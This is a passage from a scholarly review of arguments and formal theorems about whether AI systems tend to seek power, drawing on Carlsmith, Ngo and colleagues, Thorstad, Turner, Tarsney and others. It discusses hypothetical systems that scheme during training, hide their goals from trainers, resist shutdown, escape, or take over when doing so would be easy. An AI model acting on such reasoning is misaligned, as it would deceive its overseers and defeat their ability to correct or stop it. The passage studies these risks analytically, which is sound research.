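Because of this worry, Carlsmith considers whether the argument can do without these concepts. In a footnote, for which he thanks Paul Christiano, he gives a version that refers only to behaviour and how it generalizes, not to objectives, models of the world or plans. Suppose a system's behaviour promotes outcomes of some type X across a wide range of complex circumstances, and we should expect this behaviour to generalize to a new circumstance C. If seeking power in C would promote X, we should expect the system to seek power there. For the coding agent, X would be passing tests, and the evidence would be its record of getting tests to pass in many different projects.

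Carlsmith points out that the argument now depends almost entirely on whether the behaviour generalizes to C. He finds this plausible for a system trained in a wide enough range of circumstances. But if training also selected against visible misaligned power-seeking, so that the system learned to bring about X by permitted means, there is less reason to expect it to seek power in C. He asks how far such training can make a system unresponsive to the usefulness of power across all possible inputs, and notes that this resembles the question of whether training can produce a planner that ignores power.

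The LessWrong discussion of *Against Instrumental Convergence* had already addressed generalization. Its author pointed out that a neural network does not contain a utility function, although the training program that builds it uses one. The author argued that training will produce an agent that resists shutdown if it includes situations where somebody turns the agent off and it scores zero. Without such situations, the agent is unlikely to resist. A commenter answered that nobody can guarantee that training will exclude such situations. The author replied that agents often fail to learn even what their trainers intend. An agent trained on purpose to resist shutdown in one scenario would probably learn to resist only in that scenario, so it would be strange to expect reliable resistance to appear by accident.

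The author's reasoning is strongest for systems that learn separate responses to separate situations. An agentic planner does not need to have encountered an off-switch during training, because it can work out that being turned off would stop it from finishing its task. Carlsmith is open to the version without agency, but thinks the argument is strongest when it assumes that something like agentic planning will develop.

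## Later versions: time horizon and the balance of incentives

Carlsmith's 2021 argument did not rely on a utility function. It left open whether the system keeps its objective long enough to use the power it gains, and what can count against gaining that power, both of which a utility function would have settled. Later work, including Carlsmith's own, turned both points into explicit conditions.

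### Broadly scoped goals

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, apply the argument to a large neural network that developers train first on vast amounts of data and then on human feedback, with people's ratings of its behaviour determining its reward. Their notion of planning toward an "internally represented" goal is close to Carlsmith's agentic planning. One of their examples is PlaNet, an agent that learns one model of how its surroundings change and another of how much reward each state brings. At every step it generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and estimates the total reward. A network without a separate component for rating outcomes could still plan this way implicitly, and they leave open how far existing networks do.

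Ngo and colleagues illustrate instrumental convergence with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even a robot with this simple goal has a reason to survive, but they point out that survival is useful to it only until it has fetched the coffee. They therefore concentrate on broadly scoped goals, which apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. Timeframe and scale matter most for the scope premise, because a goal can apply to a wide range of tasks and still leave the system with nothing to protect once each task is over.

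In the coffee example, resisting shutdown on the way to the café would still help the robot achieve its goal, just as it would if the goal lasted for years. A short-term goal mainly reduces how much power is worth acquiring, because a robot with a ten-minute errand has no use for a factory that takes a year to build.

Ngo and colleagues nevertheless expect capable systems to learn some broadly scoped goals. Developers may train them directly on long tasks, such as scientific research or running an organization. A network may also extend a goal beyond the situations it was trained in. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a more advanced system might similarly extend instruction-following to longer and more ambitious tasks, partly because "follow instructions" may be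 simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time".

This suggestion matters for language-model agents because a lasting goal of following instructions could underlie all the objectives they are given in individual tasks. Its effect would depend on what the network had learned. If the goal is to carry out the present instruction, it gives the agent no reason to keep power after the task. If the goal is for as many instructions as possible to be followed, survival and more computing power would help with every future task. The French example fits both interpretations.

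### Goals that end with the episode

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith considered whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, and called such systems schemers. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a system that plans somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and is trained by then-standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. A schemer needs a goal that extends past its training, so Carlsmith had to define how far a goal reaches.

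Trainers usually divide training into episodes, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user, and give a reward at the end of each. Carlsmith calls such a natural-seeming unit the intuitive episode. He distinguishes it from the incentivized episode, the period over which training directly pressures the system to care about the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period can last at most six months, because nothing after 1 July can affect the training, and it may be much shorter. A system has a within-episode goal if it does not care about consequences after the incentivized episode, and a beyond-episode goal if it does.

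Trainers may misjudge how long the incentivized episode is, because training can favor actions that benefit what the trainers consider later episodes. Carlsmith imagines an agent that can either take 1 unit of reward each day or give 10 units to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, we would expect training to produce agents that take the 1 unit. When Krueger and colleagues ran tests of this kind on simple agents, one common training algorithm produced such agents. Another, Q-learning, sometimes produced agents that gave the reward away almost 90 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had set it to ignore later episodes.

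Even if trainers know the length of the incentivized episode, the system may learn a goal that goes beyond it. A system rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes could learn to maximize coins over those ten minutes or over all time, and both goals might earn the same reward in training. Carlsmith suggests that goals may have no time limit by default. For example, a system that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, which still applies after the time runs out.

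Training also works against longer-term goals. If the system spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem sometime in the next century, it gets no reward for solving it, and training makes such letters less likely. Trainers can test for such behaviour, for example by offering the coin collector fewer coins now in exchange for more later and penalizing it if it accepts. Carlsmith thinks this works best before the system understands that it is in training. After that, a system that wants coins over all time might refuse the offer to avoid being corrected.

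The letter also shows that a system can meet either the persistence premise or the scope premise without the other. An agent with a lasting utility function usually meets both, but a system could hold a task-supplied objective for only five minutes and use those minutes to influence events a century away. An agent may also keep the same narrow objective for years. A goal limited to the current episode does not by itself make a system safe. Carlsmith notes that a system that cares only about its reward in the current episode might still deceive its trainers or try to escape to get that reward, especially if the episode is long.

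### Carlsmith's prerequisites

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) goes beyond time horizons to ask what would make seeking power a system's best choice overall. He writes that people too often leave the idea of instrumental convergence amorphous, as he did in some of his own earlier work. He objects that one part of a system's motivations (the criteria by which it chooses between plans) may give it some incentive to seek power while it still has better reasons not to. He calls the behaviour that worries him "going rogue", meaning seeking to gain or keep power in problematic and unintended ways. This is close to what he called misaligned power-seeking in 2021.

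He groups the conditions for such behaviour into agency, motivation and incentive prerequisites. The first agency prerequisite is agentic planning, as described in his 2021 report. The system's behaviour in the case at hand must also result from such planning, and the system must stick to its plan long enough to carry it out. People often fail to do this when they resolve to go to the gym every day.

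The last agency prerequisite is that the system's search includes at least one plan for going rogue. A planner that ignores power would not meet this condition. Carlsmith finds it more worrying to rely on a system overlooking such a plan if the system would choose the plan once it considered it, because safety then depends on a very capable system continuing to make a mistake by its own standards.

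The system's motivations must meet two conditions. At least some of them must concern outcomes in the world, and that concern must extend far enough into the future for the system to gain power and then use it. The coffee example illustrates the second condition.

A system can have reason to seek power even when it doesn't care about the outcome for its own sake. Suppose it wants only to act as some ideal judge would approve of, and the judge would tell it to bring about a certain result. Power could help it do so. Similarly, a language-model agent could have good reason to gain control of a server to fix a bug, even if it sees fixing the bug only as a way of following instructions.

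### Four factors

The incentive prerequisites require going rogue to be rational overall, given the system's options and motivations. Carlsmith compares the best rogue option the system considers with its best non-rogue option. The system has some estimate of how likely the rogue option is to succeed. If it succeeds, the system gets what he calls the pay-out, which is the power it ends up with and the circumstances in which it would use that power. The path is what the system must do to get there.

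His example is an employee who could steal from her company by hacking into its payment system. She thinks she has about an even chance of getting away with it. If she does, she will have about $10 million, but she will also have to leave her normal life behind, move abroad and take a new identity. Whether she should try depends on four factors:

- Satisfaction is how good the best non-rogue option is for her, such as how much she likes her job and salary.
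- Ambition is how much she values the pay-out, which is the money together with a life on the run.
- Inhibition is how much she objects to what she would have to do on the way, including lying and stealing.
- Failure aversion is how much she wants to avoid trying and failing. Failing to break into the system unnoticed might be tolerable for her, but getting caught would be much worse.

Money is useful for nearly anything the employee might want, as instrumental convergence predicts, but this affects only her ambition. She may still decide against stealing because she likes her job, thinks theft is wrong or fears prison. For the weighing premise, Carlsmith has listed the factors that might outweigh her gain from power. These factors can be compared without numbers, though a later calculation can assign them.

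As in 2021, Carlsmith does not require a utility function, but he does assume that the system gives more weight to likelier outcomes. He also treats the four factors as largely separate, so that how much a system dislikes lying depends mainly on the lying and not on the other options available. He admits that this is a simplification. A person might refuse an option because choosing it over a particular alternative would be greedy, an objection that depends on the whole set of options.

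Developers can change the result by changing any of these factors. Carlsmith calls shaping what a system wants "motivation control" and shaping what it can do "option control". He thinks discussions of AI safety focus too much on making systems trustworthy enough to hold any amount of power, or on restricting them so tightly that their motives would not matter. Societies use both kinds of control to prevent crime, teaching children that stealing is wrong and also making stealing difficult. A developer might likewise train a system to be averse to breaking into computers, make break-ins less likely to succeed and offer the system a better alternative.

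He still expects companies to build systems that meet most of the agency and motivation prerequisites, and he says that existing agents already meet several of them at least weakly. He is less sure about time horizons, since many useful tasks are short and he sees no strong commercial case for systems that plan over an unlimited future. But a system might, for example, learn a version of harmlessness that includes preventing harm in the distant future, even if its developers did not intend it to. He is much less certain that the incentive prerequisites will hold, even for systems far more intelligent than humans.

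### When taking over would be easy

Carlsmith traces proponents' confidence in the classic argument to a scenario they often imagined, in which one superintelligent system has a "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom uses this term for enough superiority in technology and other respects to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger case, in which the system could take over very easily and in many different ways.

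Two of the four factors, failure aversion and inhibition, then matter much less. Failure is very unlikely, and the system has so many ways to proceed that it can probably find one that doesn't violate its rules. For example, a system that is averse to killing people may find a way to take power that doesn't count as killing by its own definition. The decision depends mainly on whether the system prefers the result of taking over to its best alternative. Even a small benefit from power is enough to make it prefer taking over, so the argument needs only a very weak form of instrumental convergence. In Bostrom's 2014 example, an AI takes over the world for such a small benefit, to make extra sure that it has made a single paperclip.

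However, "small" is relative to the alternative. Carlsmith allows that a system with no interest in ruling the world might actively dislike doing so. He also has doubts about how easily a system can get around its inhibitions. If developers could reliably instil many inhibitions, including one against anything people would disapprove of at the time, they might block most ways to take over.

If taking over would be difficult, showing that power would help the system is not enough. The system might be caught, and every feasible plan might require something it is strongly averse to, such as hacking or lying. The argument therefore also depends on how good its alternative to taking over is and how bad failure would be. Carlsmith says that the classic literature tends to neglect these details, and that his own 2021 report somewhat neglected them too.

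It is unclear which of the two cases we will face. Carlsmith thinks it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent system would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI capabilities advanced very quickly. He points out, though, that slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and could help people monitor it and secure their computers. But those systems might also go rogue, separately or together. He therefore expects that it will be much harder to avoid depending on the motives of AI systems in general than on those of a single one.

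### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that proponents have not established a form of instrumental convergence strong enough to support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. He separates the two halves of Bostrom's thesis, about what would help agents and about what they will do, and adds a third claim:

- Goal Realization: several things would increase the chance of achieving an agent's final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
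- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is about goals and does not lead to Goal Pursuit, which is about agents. Agents usually have several goals and might not sacrifice all the others for one of them. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Goal Pursuit does not lead to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either. Most people seek some money, but few seek great power at serious cost to others, and hardly anybody seeks to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most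 people would find world domination unappealing.

Thorstad's example resembles Carlsmith's employee, except that Thorstad assumes he would get away with the robbery. This rules out failure aversion as the reason for refusing, so the example shows that an agent can refuse power it could safely take. Carlsmith could answer that a system with many easy routes to power might find one that involves nothing like robbery. That answer works if the system objects only to particular actions, such as lying or breaking into computers, but not if it objects to the result, as most people would object to ruling everybody else however they came to do it. In Carlsmith's terms, a system that objects to the result has low or negative ambition, and making a takeover easier would not give it a reason to attempt one.

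Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may be a stronger claim than the fear of catastrophe requires. A single sufficiently powerful system could cause a catastrophe even if most systems did not seek power, and Carlsmith (2021) predicts only that some misaligned systems will seek it. Thorstad's broader claim is more relevant to the premise that safe systems are hard to build, since one reason to believe that premise is that power would be useful for so many possible goals.

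Thorstad then considers the argument that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that such agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned in a strict sense, but it would hardly be a reason to fear for humanity. For the argument to work, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value some other goal so much that it outweighed that harm. Thorstad is willing to grant that training will produce some misalignment and that some of it will escape detection, but he wants a reason to expect misalignment this extreme. He doesn't find one in the theorems about power-seeking either, because they are little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave.

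### A chatbot's answer about curing cancer

One reason to expect extreme misalignment is that developers may reward or instruct a system in terms that leave out something important. Russell imagines that people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours so that it can run many medical trials at once. Thorstad thinks such stories are plausible for systems whose designers must write the goal as a simple formula, but much less plausible for language models, which understand ordinary instructions and a good deal of morality.

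To illustrate this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting all living people with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, explaining that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives without causing needless harm. Thorstad concludes that the model correctly understood that it should not pursue the stated aim at any cost.

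The answers are good evidence that a language model can read a short instruction as having many of the unstated limits a person would assume, which is a problem for Russell's story as he tells it. The first answer is more informative, because Thorstad had not yet mentioned tumours. His second question named an obvious atrocity, and a model trained to be helpful and harmless would probably reject it, whatever it might do in a less obvious case.

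But Thorstad's conclusion about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns what agents will do. GPT-4o only wrote about an imaginary computer, and no patient's life depended on its response. Carlsmith observes that even if a language model can plan, planning need not drive the text it produces. The refusal therefore may not show how the model would choose between plans if it had tools, a difficult research task and a harmful shortcut. For the same reason, a chatbot that announced a plan to take over the world would not show that it had one.

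Ngo and colleagues give another reason for caution. A system can understand what its developers want without adopting it as a goal, because training selects whatever earns high reward and is easy to learn. Human feedback rewards a system for appearing harmless, and a system that is harmless can give the same answer as one that has only learned what people like to hear. Thorstad grants that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to conceal them. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was concealing anything, but this possibility makes its answer a weak guide to the far more capable systems his argument is about.

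A more informative test would put the model in the coding agent's position, where it finds an administrator's password, without mentioning the forbidden action in the prompt. If the model kept to permitted means, this would support Thorstad's view that its understanding of human values affects its choices, at least in that situation. If it explained in conversation why the action was wrong but took it anyway during the task, this would suggest that knowing the rule was not enough to outweigh the objective.

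## Mathematical results and what they assume about goals

Several researchers have tried to prove that power serves most goals. Such a proof would settle the usefulness premise, but it requires exact definitions of "goal", "power" and "most". These definitions determine how well each theorem applies to an agent that gets its objective from a prompt.

### Taking resources from a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent in a universe that consists of separate regions. At each step the agent distributes its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region limit what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility function adds up a score for the state s_i of each region:

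U(s) = Σ U_i(s_i)

The agent chooses the sequence of actions that leads to the final state with the highest total. If U_i gives every state of region i the same score, the agent is indifferent to that region.

The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan within one region that eventually returns all the resources it uses and yields some extra. Building solar panels is an example, since they eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and let u be the highest total score it can reach in the other regions without region i's resources. If a cheap lunch in region i is compatible with an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from region i, though others may not. If the extra resources make possible a plan elsewhere that scores more than u, every optimal plan takes resources from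 region i. A third theorem covers agents that care about region i. If Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores the agent gives to the region's states, and the plan elsewhere scores more than u + Δ, every optimal plan still takes resources from region i.

They illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent gains one unit of energy by burning a bit, which ruins it permanently, and uses one unit to change a 0 to a 1. It maximizes the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose its home region has weight 1 and contains four 0s, while a neighbouring region has weight w and contains four 1s. If the agent leaves the neighbour alone, it can burn two home bits and use the energy to set the other two to 1, for a total of 2 + 4w. If it burns all four neighbouring bits instead, it can set all four home bits to 1, for a total of 4. It should burn the neighbour's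 bits when 4 > 2 + 4w, that is, when w is below one half.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent with no preferences about the region where humans live would strip it of resources whenever this yielded a net gain. It would trade with humans only as long as trade brought in more than force. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that this is plausible but not new, since people already use up things they care little about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans. He argues that the weight the agent gives each region comes from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who could give the human region a large weight. The same theorems would then predict that the agent moves resources into that region. He is right that nothing in the model makes a low weight likely.

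Each of these theorems is about one utility function, not most goals. The agent keeps that function until the final state, so the model assumes the persistence premise. The scope premise appears as the condition that the extra resources must raise the total above u. If the home region already contains four 1s, the agent gains nothing by burning its neighbour. This condition makes the result easier to apply to a single task than the later results, because we can ask directly whether extra resources would improve the task's outcome before it ends. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that literal maximization would require a more or less omniscient agent. Their agent also stands outside its universe, so the model represents survival only awkwardly, for example by letting certain states of certain regions end the agent's influence.

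### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes a claim about most goals. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. Each process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. A reward function R represents the goal by assigning a number to every state. The agent collects the reward of each state it visits, but a reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. A policy tells the agent which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy collects the largest discounted total.

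They define a state's power as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, over a range of possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, power grows with options just as the average best score did in the discussion of Carlsmith. A state the agent can never leave, such as shutdown, has a power of 1/2, and a state where it can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3.

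Their main example is an agent that can shut down, enter a room on its left or enter a room on its right, and can never come back. Each room contains two states that it can move between. In the right room it can stay in either state, but in the left room it can stay in only one of them. If we rename the states, everything the agent can do in the left room corresponds to something it can do in the right room, which also offers more. According to the first theorem, if the futures available from state s include such a renamed copy of those available from s′, then

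POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ)

Here "≥most" means that, for any probability distribution over reward functions, at least as many of its variants give s more power than s′ as give s′ more power than s. The variants come from permuting the states, which reassigns rewards among them. A second theorem covers two actions that lead into separate regions, each of which the agent can enter only through that action. If one region's futures include a renamed copy of the other's, at least as many variants make entering it more likely to be optimal as make entering the other more likely to be optimal. In this sense, most reward functions favour the right room over the left one, and either room over shutdown.

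The size of this advantage depends on γ. If γ = 0, the agent cares only about the reward in the next state. If every state's reward also comes from the same distribution, entering the left room is as likely to be optimal as entering the right one. Having more options helps only an agent that cares about later rewards, which is the scope premise again. When the agent instead maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, optimal policies tend to go toward larger sets of final states.

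The theorems assume that the agent's goal is a fixed reward function and that the agent pursues it optimally. Rewards belong to states, not actions, so the function can discourage a method only by giving a low reward to the states the method passes through. Turner and colleagues say that their results also hold if we know the reward function exactly, but the results then describe variants of the function, not what this particular agent will do. For example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else will shut down.

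### One end state against two

Suppose an agent can stop, which leads to end state X, or continue, which lets it choose between end states Y and Z. Each end state gets a random reward, drawn independently from the same distribution. Continuing is best unless X has the highest reward. Since the three are equally likely to have it, continuing is best for 2/3 of reward functions. If continuing gives the agent a choice of k end states, the share is k/(k + 1).

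Now suppose that people choose the tasks. They mostly want the agent to do something and then stop, so for 90 per cent of the tasks they assign, X is the best outcome. For example, each of the two rankings with X at the top might account for 45 per cent of tasks, and each of the other four for 2.5 per cent. Continuing is then best for only 10 per cent of tasks. Four of the six rankings still favour continuing, so the theorem is as true as before. In symbols, the share of tasks that favour continuing is

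Σ μ(θ), summed over every ranking θ in which Y or Z is at the top

where μ(θ) is the fraction of tasks with that ranking. The theorem tells us how many terms there are in the sum, but says nothing about their sizes.

Thorstad calls this kind of omission "designer neutrality". He argues that we want to know what is likely to happen given the choices human designers will make, not what would happen if nobody used any judgment. He says that designers may find it hard to choose well, but that this claim needs a separate argument.

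A low share is not always reassuring. If continuing to run would serve the task better in 10 per cent of cases, an agent that carries out a million tasks would meet 100,000 such cases. People who want an agent to run a company may also assign mainly tasks that it can't do after it has stopped. And the agent may plan toward something other than what people meant by the task. These are reasons to investigate the actual distribution of tasks or objectives, which counting all rankings equally doesn't help us do.

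### Decision-makers that change with a parameter

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, do without the assumption that agents act optimally. They describe a decision-maker by a function f(B | θ), the probability that it brings about some outcome in the set B when its parameter is θ. The parameter could be a utility function or the reward function that developers use to train it. A decision-maker is retargetable from set A to set B if, whenever θ makes it favour A, we can permute θ so that it favours B. The stronger version requires n different permutations that each do this. It also requires the permuted parameters to be distinct from one another and to belong to Θ, the set of parameters we are considering. The theorem then says that, among the variants of any θ,

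(number that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A)

One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man. The player can go one way and let a ghost eat him at once, or go the other way and reach an apple or a cherry. Suppose his utility function gives 10 to dying, 5 to one fruit and 0 to the other. He will choose to die, but if we swap the score for dying with that of either fruit, he will choose to live. This gives n = 2, so at least twice as many variants favour living as favour dying. The ghost corresponds to X in the earlier example, and the fruits to Y and Z. In Montezuma's Revenge, another video game, the player has five possible first moves. An agent that picks the move with the highest immediate reward goes down only if that move has the highest score. Its score can be swapped with that of any of the four other moves, so n = 4.

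The theorem also covers decision-makers that do not plan. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples ignores the parameter and picks an outcome at random. In Pac-Man, it stays alive 2/3 of the time, but it has no goal that staying alive serves. Another example takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. The theorem does not cover a decision-maker that always chooses death, because it is not retargetable. The theorem applies very widely, but its conclusion is only about how many parameter settings lead to which outcomes. It supports instrumental convergence only with the added planning premise that the system chooses outcomes for how well they serve a goal.

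Turner and Tadepalli mainly have training in mind. They describe retargetability as a property of the training process, whose parameter is the reward function, and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy. Like Carlsmith, they caution that a trained agent's goal need not match its reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, accordingly predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power, for most settings of the reward function, "insofar as" they optimize the reward from their training.

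### Whether a prompt can be the parameter

The definition allows θ to be a prompt. The model's weights would then stay fixed, and f(B | θ) would be the probability that the agent ends up in B after receiving θ. Turner and Tadepalli come close to this idea in their introduction, where they argue that agents may seek power because people can direct them toward many tasks. A language model that follows instructions is retargetable in the everyday sense, since replacing "stop when you have summarized the inbox" with "keep watching the inbox" will probably change what it does. Researchers can measure this by changing only the prompt.

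Two conditions in the definition cause difficulties. One is that the permutations must turn every prompt that favours A into a prompt that favours B. This is easy for prompts that name an end state, since we can replace "finish in X" with "finish in Y". But a normal prompt doesn't give outcomes scores that we could swap. Training also makes a model partly insensitive to its prompt. If a model refuses to copy itself to another server whatever the instructions, then for that outcome it resembles the decision-maker that always chooses death.

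The other difficulty is that the permuted prompts must belong to Θ. If Θ contains every possible text, they do, but nearly all of those texts are prompts that nobody would write. If Θ contains only the tasks people assign, some of the permuted prompts may be missing. Suppose people only assign tasks with three of the six rankings: X > Y > Z, X > Z > Y and Y > X > Z. Swapping X and Y turns X > Y > Z into Y > X > Z, which people assign, but turns X > Z > Y into Y > Z > X, which they don't. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and two of the three rankings people assign favour stopping.

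A prompt can therefore serve as the parameter for outcomes where the model follows the prompt, as long as we choose a set of prompts that is closed under the swaps. The theorem would then show that most prompts in that set lead to outcomes that require the agent to keep running. We couldn't infer from this how often users will write such prompts, but the result is relevant to misuse, because someone who wants the agent to keep running needs to find only one prompt that makes it do so.

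### Goals that fit the training data

Developers do not pick goals at random from all possible reward functions, since training rules out many of them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take this into account. They consider an agent that is trained with some reward function and later faces a new situation in which it can shut down. They show that, under certain assumptions, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state, which the agent can keep returning to, can retarget the agent away from shutdown without changing any of the rewards it received in training. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect the recurrent state's reward repeatedly. The argument requires the discount factor γ to be high enough for the repeated rewards to add up.

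Suppose γ = 0.9, so that receiving a reward r at every step is worth r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r in total, while the shutdown reward is received only once. If the recurrent state has reward 1 and shutdown has reward 12, their totals are 10 and 12, and the agent shuts down. Swapping the rewards changes the totals to 120 and 1, so the agent avoids shutdown. If the agent already prefers the recurrent state, a swap often doesn't change its choice. For example, if the recurrent state has reward 5 and shutdown has reward 1, the totals are 50 and 1 before the swap and 10 and 5 after it. Swaps therefore turn agents away from shutdown more often than toward it. If γ = 0, the recurrent state's reward also counts only once, and this difference disappears.

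This result is more relevant to what trained systems will do, because it counts only reward functions that agree with the training data. It still treats swapped rewards as equally good guesses about what the agent has learned, although training may favour some of them, such as the simpler ones. It also concerns a goal that the agent forms in training and carries into new situations, unlike an objective from a prompt. If a prompted task ends after three steps, the agent can collect the recurrent state's reward at most three times. With rewards of 1 for that state and 12 for shutdown, and no discounting, it would get 3 from the recurrent state and 12 from shutdown. The result could still apply to any lasting goals that a language model acquires in training, which the objectives in its prompts would not replace.

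### Random goals without a Markov model

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that the earlier theorems assume too much about goals and environments. He uses decision trees, in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to one of a finite set of outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility and can have any utility function. To represent ignorance about its goal, he draws the function from a probability distribution that stays the same when outcomes swap scores. The distribution also cannot rule out any region of possible scores, and it must give zero probability to functions that score all outcomes equally.

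In this framework an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Tarsney proves the following:

- If one position offers every lottery that another offers, and some more besides, a random agent is more likely to choose it than the other. It is not certain to, since the additional lotteries may be of no use to it.
- If one position extends the other's range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Money or computing power might have this effect if it raised an agent's chances of reaching any goal at all.
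- If one position extends a relabelled version of the other's range in every direction, the agent is again more likely to choose it but not certain to.

Survival usually counts as power in this sense. A destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, and if it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, surviving can only add to its options. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that some definitions of power make it trivially useful. Tarsney admits that his first results are elementary, but replies that they also show an agent may accept some risk or sacrifice to gain power. These results assume that the agent is certain its utilities will never change. A language-model agent that expects a new prompt after each task meets this assumption only within a task.

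Real choices usually give an agent some possibilities and take away others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict how random agents will choose among them. In his example, there are three outcomes and an agent chooses between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others with 1/5 each. An agent that gives two outcomes a score of 1 and the third 0 gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 4/5 in the second. An agent that gives only one outcome a score of 1 gets 1/2 in the first and 3/5 in the second. Which position is better depends on how easily the agent is satisfied, so we have to know something about its goal. Similarly, an instruction to do anything except delete the data resembles the easily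 satisfied agent, and an instruction to win a particular contract resembles the other.

Tarsney sees an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can offer an expected-utility maximizer more, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that instrumental convergence may predict a good deal about agents with a good chance of such power, unless they already expect a very good outcome without it or seeking it has serious drawbacks. It may predict little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it is risky.

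He leaves open how likely a random agent is to seek power when it might fail. The example with end states X, Y and Z gives a rough idea. Let the scores be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose that an attempt to continue succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to the lowest possible score, 0. Continuing is then best for 2p/3 of reward functions, which is 2/3 if success is certain, 1/2 if p = 0.75 and 1/3 if p = 0.5. If success would make 99 end states reachable instead of two, the share is 0.99p. For these random goals, adding options can't make up for poor odds when failure is as bad as possible. This agrees with Carlsmith's view that an agent's aversion to failure matters much less when taking over is easy.

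Agents might also object to seeking power in itself. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, this aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power for its own sake, so agents might still choose power more often than not. This is reasonable given the ignorance he assumes, but developers try to train systems to avoid misaligned power-seeking, so we know something about their preferences. Tarsney also says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random.

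Gallow's own results are more limited. As Thorstad reports them, if we assume little about an agent's designers, we can expect it to be inclined to preserve its options, keep its current goals and leave less of the future to chance. These are biases across possible agents, so a particular agent may lack them, just as only 2/3 of reward functions favour continuing. Gallow doesn't find a comparable bias toward power over people. He argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to interact with. He also distinguishes a bias toward preserving options from a bias toward making it as likely as possible that they remain. An agent with the first bias might decline to shut down but do nothing to stop people from switching it off later.

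### Thorstad's challenges to the count

Turner and colleagues suggest that their results extend beyond options, and conjecture that optimal policies with a discount factor γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that this does not follow, because the theorems are about avoiding shutdown and having power, in the sense of being well placed to collect reward. An agent could use such power to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. To show that it would disempower people, one would have to say what it wants and what would satisfy it.

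Thorstad also questions whether the number of options is a stable quantity. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. These could be internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a renamed copy of everything the agent can do in either room, so according to the theorem most reward functions favour entering it. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that the dream states are all much the same, then counting states doesn't predict behaviour, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support.

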